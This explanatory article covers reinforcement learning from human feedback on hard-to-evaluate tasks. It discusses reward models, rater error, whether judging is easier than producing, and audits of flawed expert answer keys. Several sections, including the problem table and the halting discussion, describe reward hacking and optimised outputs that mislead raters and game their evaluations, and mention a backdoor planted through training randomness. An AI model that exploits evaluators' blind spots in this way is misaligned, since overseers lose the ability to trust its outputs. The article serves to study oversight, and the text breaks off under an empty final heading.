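# Human feedback on tasks that are hard to evaluate, and how human evaluation is gamed

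## How does human feedback train an AI system?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers then optimise the system to score well on those predictions. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and the developers of many leading chatbots have used it since. RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it after a language model has trained on web text and learned to imitate example answers, and before reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF matters most when no program can check the answers, so its results depend heavily on how well people judge.

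People have long argued that training with human feedback fails once outputs become too complex for humans to judge reliably. Understanding where it would fail requires some detail about the procedure.

### Why developers turned to human judgement

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Somebody has to supply the reward. In a video game it can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg or a good summary, and a slightly wrong formula can reward behaviour nobody wanted. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that quit a game early because quitting avoided a negative reward. Developers can instead have the system imitate demonstrations, but that requires someone who can perform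 the task well, and the resulting system has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither specify nor demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built their method on this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters watched pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents that had access to the true reward. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. None of them could have demonstrated a backflip in that body, and it is unclear what formula would have rewarded one.

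Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from pairwise preferences to two independent papers published in 2011. Christiano and colleagues later applied it at a larger scale. They used a learned model in place of the rater most of the time, so people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. For the Atari games, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

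Concerns about human judgement predate this success. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to base its reward on how happy the user would be after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can inspect every training run for that long, so they use quicker signals, such as "does the user seem happy when they see the office?" A robot can do well on that signal by hiding the mess under the rug. They called this problem scalable oversight, and in their version evaluators lacked time. Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. This is harder because a judge who lacks the skills may still be wrong after hours of inspection.

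### From comparisons to a reward model

Suppose a chatbot has a 90-page commercial lease in front of it, and a user asks whether the tenant may leave early. The chatbot has already learned to answer questions by imitating examples. Developers have it write two answers:

- Answer A is short and confident. The tenant may leave after the third year with six months' notice, as a clause on page 12 provides.
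- Answer B is longer and more hedged. It cites the same clause, then adds that under a schedule on page 71 the tenant loses this right after any late payment of rent, and that the tenant has paid late once.

Answer B is correct. A rater with ten minutes turns to page 12, finds the clause and picks A.

Developers collect many thousands of such choices, across many documents and questions, and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced, so that it outputs a single number for a question and an answer together. The standard link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

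P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt (the lease and the question), r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

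Fitting penalises the model for bad predictions. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. When A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty over all the comparisons.

No step in this procedure checks whether the rater was right. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but random mistakes favour neither answer. The mistake about the lease is a systematic error, one that raters tend to share. Suppose seven raters in ten choose A. The best-fitting difference in scores is then the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85 in A's favour. Adding a thousand more raters of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but no more correct.

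### Optimising the policy

The chatbot is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. In the last step the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first term, y is an answer that the policy writes to prompt x, and the average is taken over many prompts and answers. In the second, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the starting model's. For a single answer, the drift is the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start. KL is the average of this drift over the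 answers that the policy writes. Developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the starting model would have written some answer once in a thousand attempts and the policy now writes it once in ten, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.46, which a higher score has to offset.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes using this objective to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and gives two purposes for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for outputs that are very different.

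The penalty offers little protection against the mistake about the lease, because answer A is ordinary text. Suppose the chatbot can give only answers A and B, starts out giving each half the time, and A scores 0.85 higher. The exact solution to the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1, the chatbot gives A 70% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real systems have far more possible answers and their scores come on different scales, but the same effect holds generally, and optimisation can make a chatbot repeat a majority's mistake almost every time.

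### Three quantities and two gaps

"How good the answer is" can mean three different things. True quality is how people would judge an output if they had full knowledge, skill and time. For the lease, that is the verdict of a property lawyer who has read all 90 pages. Human approval is the judgement an actual rater gives within practical limits, which here are ten minutes and page 12. The reward model's score is a prediction of that approval. Developers care about true quality, but they collect human approval and train the system to increase the reward model's score.

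The judgement gap is the difference between true quality and human approval, and the prediction gap is the difference between human approval and the reward model's score. Both appeared in experiments by Christiano and colleagues. In one test on the game Pong, they replaced the human rater with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and they collected all its comparisons at the start of training. Some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. Since the program's judgements were always correct, the failure came entirely from the reward model's predictions. On another game, Qbert, agents that learned from the program's comparisons eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while the agent that learned from people never got past the first level. The researchers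 suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to judge. Only one run used human raters, so this is weak evidence of a judgement gap.

Developers have good tools against the prediction gap. They can collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes, and raise β to strengthen the KL penalty. Without that penalty, language models often drift into nonsense that the reward model scores highly, but people spot nonsense easily. Some developers drop the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, using what Lambert calls direct alignment algorithms. The judgement gap remains in every case, because even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would still prefer answer A. The argument that RLHF fails on hard tasks rests on this gap.

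The size of the gap depends on the task. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project whose raters thought well of summaries that its researchers considered fairly poor. So they gave their own raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and sent regular feedback, after which raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. After training on these raters' judgments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that readers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated examples. These summaries were shorter than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), and anyone could check them by reading a Reddit post. The lease is closer to what this literature calls a hard-to-evaluate task, one on which human approval is an unreliable guide to true quality. A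 figure like 61% would be much harder to interpret there, because it also measures approval. When training and testing rely on the same kind of judge, testing may not reveal errors in the judgments used for training.

### Which problems can better practice fix?

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the most thorough list of what can go wrong. It sorts 23 problems into tractable ones, which developers could address with better methods while still using RLHF, and fundamental ones, which could be overcome only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Ten of the 23 are fundamental. Five of those, along with two of the tractable ones, directly concern hard tasks and fallible judges.

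| Problem | Class | Reason for the class |
|---|---|---|
| People make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks help |
| Raters do not see everything that determines quality (partial observability) | Tractable | Developers can show raters all that the policy observes |
| People cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity have limits |
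| Outputs can mislead people and so game their evaluations | Fundamental | Human fallibility persists, above all under optimisation pressure |
| Better feedback costs more | Fundamental | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Richer kinds of feedback are slower to collect | Fundamental | Detailed annotation takes more effort |
| Optimising an imperfect stand-in for the goal leads to reward hacking (a high score without the intended result) | Fundamental | An imperfect reward model always leaves an opening |

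The entry on richer feedback is less obvious than the others. A comparison is quick to make, but it does not record how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters always value one action at 1. They value another at 10 when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The second action averages 4 but loses 60% of the comparisons. The entry on reward hacking belongs under both gaps because, as Casper and colleagues write, reward models "are trained to reflect human approval instead of human benefit".

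Calling a problem "fundamental" is a weaker claim here than it sounds, partly because it depends on where RLHF stops and another method begins. If a rater consults an AI assistant that has found page 71, people still give feedback and a reward model still learns from it, so one could reasonably call that RLHF or a new method. The reason given for each classification is also only a sentence or two long, and the one for difficult tasks appeals to superhuman models, which leaves open how soon the problem will arise. Casper and colleagues call the distinction soft and say that better practice can ease many of the fundamental problems. They also credit RLHF with reducing reward hacking relative to hand-written rewards, so flawed human feedback may still be better than a flawed hand-written reward.

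The lease shows that the line between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. Partial observability counts as tractable because developers can give raters all the information, and the rater did have all 90 pages. But Casper and colleagues concede that limited time and attention can leave a person in effect unable to see information they have been given. They also cite a simulated robot hand that only appeared, from the raters' angle, to be reaching for an object. If the rater would have found the schedule on page 71 with another two hours, the problem is the cost of rater time. If the rater would have read the schedule and misunderstood it, more time would not have helped, and the problem is the limits of human ability.

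## Is judging an answer easier than producing it?

The lease shows how human feedback can go wrong on one document. The claim that it will go wrong generally, as AI systems take on harder work, needs several steps:

1. The training signal comes from human judgements, so it is no better than they are.
2. People's ability to judge outputs grows more slowly than the difficulty of the outputs.
3. The resulting errors are systematic, so they do not average out over many raters.
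4. Optimisation finds the outputs that exploit these errors.
5. Spending more money on feedback does not remove the errors.

If all five premises hold, then beyond some level of difficulty, further training raises human approval without raising true quality. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute defend a similar claim about research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They expect training on human feedback to concentrate an AI's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and they doubt that better judges or review procedures would be enough.

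The second premise matters because if people could judge every output reliably, there would be no errors for optimisation to exploit. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the premise with a graph in the 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. One line shows the difficulty of the tasks AI can attempt, which rises as AI improves. The other shows the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate, which stays the same. Leike expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the lines cross. But Leike also defended the principle that evaluating an answer is easier than generating one, which counts against the premise.

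### The case that judging is easier

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had already made it an explicit assumption of their research plan that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. "Easier" could mean less labour, fewer insights, or less computation in a formal sense. If they are right, people can train systems to do things they cannot do themselves, as Christiano and colleagues did with the backflip, and then use those systems to help judge harder work.

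They noted an exception for yes-or-no questions. Anyone can answer "yes" when asked whether the tenant may leave early, but checking that answer means reading the lease. They thought the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce. This is harder to apply to the lease example, because Answer A's explanation, the clause on page 12, is accurate but incomplete, and a rater has to know what else is in the lease to notice the omission.

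Leike defends the principle most fully in a 2022 essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, with many examples from everyday life. Spectators who could never play professional football can see who is winning, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build. Managers assess employees in a fraction of the time the work takes. Leike argues that if these assessments were no better than chance, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

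In the essay's example from academic research, Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees that assessed the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, though two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% by chance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) uses a lower figure, about 66% from the conference's 2021 consistency study, as the accuracy of human reviewers. Neither the 77% nor the 66% measures whether the reviewers were right, because committees that share a systematic error will agree on it.

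*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual argument that judging an answer should be easier than producing one, because only producing it requires searching a vast space of possibilities. It adds that where no exact check exists, the judgement is only approximate, so choosing outputs by it raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any of them is correct.

Experiments on AI models also suggest that judging is easier, though one is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows only that their checking was more accurate than approving every step, which would have been right exactly as often as the steps were.

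*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares how many tool calls AI agents made to find answers to research questions with how many they made to check them. Checking took fewer calls on most tasks, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. This is evidence against the second premise, at least for questions whose answers an agent can confirm by searching.

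### What P versus NP implies

Leike's essay also draws on computer science. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. They call the class of such problems P. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is in NP. A computer can check a completed grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes, but the known methods for completing a very large grid can take impossibly long.

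The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe the answer is no, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

The question remains open, although in October 2026 AI overturned a related belief. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which set a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve 3SAT. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with three terms, can all hold at once. As Aaronson (2026) describes it, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as e^(n/√(log n)), where n is the number of variables. That breaks the limit but still grows faster than any fixed power of n. An algorithm that stayed within a fixed power would have proved that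 P equals NP.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has replied that P versus NP gives little support to the general principle that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Theorists define NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, some of those problems are hard to solve, but this does not show how many of the problems that people care about are easy to check.

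A similar selection affects the everyday examples. Leike points out that a sport is only worth watching if the audience can tell who is winning, which also means contests nobody can judge don't become popular. The essay also gives a counterexample. Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits and ingredients their sellers claim, but buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out, so poor products flood the market.

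### The halting example

Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is enough. But no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and one version of the proof is short. Suppose somebody had a checker that always gave the right answer. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when run on its own text. The contrary program then loops forever if the checker answers yes and stops if it answers no. When the contrary program is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is therefore wrong about this program, which contradicts the assumption.

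Even short programs can be hard to judge. A few lines of code can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if they find one. Deciding whether that program ever halts would mean settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

Producing an answer can be easier than judging one when the producer can choose a simple case and the judge has to deal with whatever arrives. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) points out that in grammar, a parser must take a sentence as given, while a writer may be free to pick an easy one. If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can judge other people's answers by comparison. When there are many correct answers, producing one gets easier, but knowing one is no longer enough to judge the rest. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025)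 compares this to a dartboard, which is easier to hit when it is bigger, though it can still be hard to say exactly where its edge is.

Defenders of the principle answer that a judge can accept only programs that obviously halt, such as those without loops or recursion, and ask for another attempt when given anything else. This rejects many programs that do halt, but each of those mistakes leads only to another attempt. The judge just has to avoid accepting a bad program, which is much easier than sorting all programs correctly.

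Judging becomes hard again when the producer is, in effect, an adversary. Some programs look certain to halt but don't, and a producer that searches for whatever gets past the judge will tend to find them. This can happen without bad intent, because RLHF makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the reason for the score. In the lease example, sending back unclear answers would make matters worse, because answer A is clear and the rater would send back only answer B.

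Leike accepts part of this. He warns that adversarial inputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, and gives the example of someone who plants a hidden weakness in an AI model by controlling only the randomness in its training. A reviewer who did not know the trick would miss the weakness. He also suggests that when reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code, rewriting it may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

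Much then depends on whether people can recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. Leike thinks they usually can, at least in code, where checking a report of a bug on a particular line is far easier than finding the bug. This is the main reason people hope AI critics can help judges. Sceptics reply that confirming one flaw is a different task from establishing that no flaws remain.

Defenders of the view that judging an answer is easier than producing it have asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise after someone has explained them. Sceptics reply that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. Software allows a partial test, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. People can rarely demonstrate a flaw in legal advice or an economic forecast so quickly.

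### Verifier's law and six tasks

If some tasks are much easier to judge than others, AI should learn them faster. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei, an AI researcher, gives five conditions:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
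- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality.
- The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet every condition except the one about ranking. As Wei acknowledges, a benchmark that failed the others would be unlikely to become popular, so this record is weak evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. "Proportional" is also loose, since Wei offers no measure of either quantity. But the conditions help identify what makes a task hard to verify. Property lawyers would probably agree about the lease, so it meets the condition on agreement, but it fails the one on speed, and a ten-minute rating does not track quality closely.

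Developers can sometimes make answers to a task easier to check by preparing in advance. With an answer key, anyone can check a solution to a competition problem, and with good test cases, reviewers don't have to read every line of a program.

The law predicts only that AI will be harder to train on tasks that are hard to verify. The argument against scaling human feedback is more pessimistic, because it predicts that training on those tasks will appear to succeed even when it fails.

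Six tasks show how differently the two kinds of difficulty can combine:

| Task | Producing a good one | Judging one |
|---|---|---|
| Large sudoku | Hard: there are many combinations to try | Easy: each row, column and box follows a simple rule |
| Mathematical proof | Hard | Easy if a computer can check every step, often hard if referees have to |
| Large codebase | Hard: it can take a team years | Easy to see whether it runs, hard to rule out hidden flaws |
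| Essay full of factual claims | Easy for a writer who knows the facts | Hard: the judge has to look up each claim |
| Research agenda | Hard | Hard until somebody carries it out |
| Long-term policy | Hard | Hard: effects take years and have many other causes |

Wei observes that a team might need years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Leike observes that a large codebase may contain many subtle bugs that reviewers miss. Both are right, because they are describing different properties. Users can easily judge the behavior they notice, even when more important properties, such as whether the code has subtle bugs, are hard to judge.

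Even specialists can disagree about proofs that people have to check by reading. In 2025 the complexity theorists Eric Allender and Ryan Williams called for a journal to withdraw an article and for its publisher to investigate how the article passed peer review. Computational Complexity (2025) published their protest and later linked to a reply by the article's authors. Some experts misjudged the article, whichever side is right.

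Of the tasks in the table, only the essay is plainly harder to judge than to produce. Wei cites Brandolini's law, a saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. But this compares the effort of judging an essay with that of writing one without regard for whether it is true. A writer who has to research the facts first may do as much work as the judge.

Asked in the 2023 talk how well human institutions evaluate complicated work, Leike gave the example of long-term economic policy and doubted that there is a good system for telling which policies are good.

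### Can people recognise good research?

The dispute has been sharpest over research, because Leike's plan is for AI systems to do alignment research while people evaluate it. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike said that what makes alignment research good is "a really difficult question", but maintained that such research is easier to evaluate than to produce. One of Leike's arguments is that if nobody could recognise a good proposal, human researchers would have a problem too, because whoever found a solution would be unable to convince anyone else to use it.

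Critics have replied that people are more likely to be convinced too easily. Informal arguments in philosophy and cryptography have often persuaded readers despite hidden flaws. Proposals by human researchers may contain honest mistakes, but nobody has optimised them to look right while being wrong.

Some critics make the point by counting. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them would actually work. A system that picked at random among the promising ones would succeed once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. But the same argument would apply to human authors, whose promising ideas surely work more often than that. Most human authors are trying to write something true, not picking at random among persuasive documents, and their readers rely on this.

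The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. In a 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he imagines a detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi. The detective is right to find it convincing, partly because it came from an ordinary person, whereas a superintelligence could invent an equally good one. People who judge AI research cannot yet rely on the process in the same way.

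Carlsmith also argues that some kinds of research are much easier to judge than others. The easiest kind aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary empirical science is harder to judge, but researchers can test its predictions. Conceptual research has no such number or test, so people can judge it only by thinking about it, and Carlsmith considers their record in philosophy, futurism and political debate discouraging. Alignment needs some conceptual work, for example to argue that a new system is safe before anyone deploys it. Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because empirical research could show which evaluation methods work and so help with the conceptual part.

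An experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored ideas from human experts and from an AI system. Now 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, which took 103 hours on average, and reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The overall scores, out of ten, changed as follows:

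| Source of ideas | Before the work | After the work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (19 ideas) | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI system (24 ideas) | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The reversal in the ranking could be due to chance, but the larger fall in scores for the AI's ideas is statistically significant. On most criteria, an idea's score before it was carried out was only weakly related to its score afterwards. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, and had overlooked problems that the results later revealed. Their errors systematically favoured the AI's ideas over the human ones. The experiment covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the later scores are human judgements too. Even so, it suggests that judging a research idea from its proposal is a poor substitute for trying it.

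Scientists have often made up for poor judgement by testing ideas. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot safely rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken safety assessment might lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

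The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that judging always falls behind, since it does not on sudoku and many search tasks. But the argument against scaling human feedback needs only the weaker premise that some important tasks are hard to judge. These tasks may still be easier to judge than to do. Twelve hours of reviewing is far less work than 1,000 hours of research, but the reviewers can still miss an important error.

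## How accurately do people judge difficult AI outputs?

Researchers can count a judge's errors only if they know the right answers. For hard questions, they usually rely on an answer key written by an expert who solved each problem. In 2025 and 2026, several teams rechecked such keys, partly because AI systems kept disagreeing with them, and found many errors. These errors make judges' accuracy harder to measure, but they are also evidence that specialists misjudge hard answers, because specialists wrote and reviewed the keys.

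### Errors in experts' own solutions

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, with solutions, supplied by specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers had AI agents attempt the problems and compared the agents' final answers with the specialists'.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. The researchers took these cases back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once the experts fixed these errors, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

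These experts had the relevant skill and far more than ten minutes. But "several" is too vague to give an error rate, and some of the mistakes may have come from AI tools that some of the experts had used on their problems. If Astra and an expert made the same mistake, nobody had a reason to recheck the answer.

Here, experts marked correct answers wrong because they compared them with their own mistaken solutions. A reward model trained on those first verdicts would have learned to favour the experts' mistakes. But the experts recognised their errors once a conflicting answer made them recheck their work, which fits Leike's view that flaws are easy to confirm after somebody points them out. The conflict was easy to notice because the two answers were different numbers, whereas the rater of the lease gets no such warning about page 71.

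*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six sets of physics test questions. Physics PhD students reviewed 250 questions from four of the sets on which the original grading had marked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. They blamed the question or the answer key in 143 cases, the grading in 95 and the model in 12.

The 95 grading errors are weak evidence about how well people grade, because 88 of them came from two tests that software graded by fixed rules. On one problem, the software gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. The 143 flawed questions do reflect human work, although some were merely ambiguous or left out an assumption.

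Others were plain mistakes. One question asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is an angle between two stars. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so the answer key's −√2 is impossible. The key's author derived the right expression but made an arithmetic error in the last step, which should have given 2 − √2.

Because the students looked only at rejected answers, their results don't show how common bad questions are overall. Specialists reviewed all 50 questions in a fifth set, on condensed matter theory, regardless of how the model had answered, and found flaws in 30. They found flaws in 21 of the 56 questions they reviewed from the sixth set.

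In 196 cases, two of the PhD students reviewed the same question, and they gave it the same label in 140 (71%). In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one student blamed the question and the other blamed the grading, so the pairs agreed on whether the model was at fault 89% of the time. The students had seen an AI-written preliminary review, which may have brought their verdicts closer together and may have favoured the model.

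### Five minutes per question

One of the six sets was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 subject experts contributed. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led the project, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes its review process. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each submission one to three reviews, and organisers and expert reviewers then approved the best submissions. But reviewers did not have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

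FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published literature and found about 29% wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of this synthetic element, and it is probably a solid. The exam's makers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and reported that experts disagreed on 18% of them, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

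The exam's design probably raised these figures. It accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it. A model that answered correctly counted as failing if the answer key was wrong, so this filter favoured questions with wrong keys. The 29% and 18% figures are therefore not reliable estimates of how often experts in a hurry make errors in general.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, rechecked all 2,500 questions with teams of experts and help from AI models. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions corrected only an explanation or notation, rather than a wrong answer. On questions where the wording or the answer did change, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. AI solutions had helped to identify and repair the flawed questions, so part of this rise may come from the answer key moving towards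 answers that AI models tend to give.

None of these audits gave the same reviewers different amounts of time, so we can't tell whether they missed errors because they rushed or because they lacked skill. Reviewers should catch a slip like the −√2 if they have a few more minutes. But people who knew the subject well spent much longer on *TheoPhysEval* and still missed its errors.

### Confident wording and false acceptance

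The audits mostly found experts rejecting correct answers. The argument against scaling human feedback depends more on the opposite error, accepting wrong answers, because training can exploit it. In an early experiment on code, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, and gave some of them an AI assistant. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code, by the researchers' assessment, but were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant is long out of date. The participants were also writing code as well as judging it, so the result does not isolate how well they judged.

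Presentation can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles. Raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers. The wrong answer in the lease example is also the more assertive one.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They compared each rater's scores for three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Three pairs is a very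 small sample, and the result depends on the researchers' view that the wordings were equivalent. And the raters judged requests, which are easier to read than a long AI output.

### Choices that people do not recognise

A rater can be wrong about an output and still hold a stable opinion of it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone reversed their opinions. The method comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people picked the more attractive of two faces and an experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants in those experiments noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

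Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to choose the better answer in each of 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public dataset of human preferences. After some of the choices, a new page showed an answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

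Some participants defended the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. When the page substituted the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

This does not mean that 91% of the choices were arbitrary, because Wu recorded each choice before making the swap, and the new page showed one answer with nothing to compare it to. The reasons people wrote fitted the answer they had originally chosen in 69 cases, fitted the substitute in 42, and were too vague to fit either in 71, such as "Good response. I like it". Participants were evidently paying little attention to the second page, but many still remembered something about their choice. Professional raters, who often see both answers throughout, may do better.

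In the same experiment, participants' choices matched the dataset's existing crowdworker labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, since many of these conversations have no single best answer. Even so, such low agreement between crowdworkers may matter more for RLHF than the experiment's more striking result.

### Ratings that change when people repeat them

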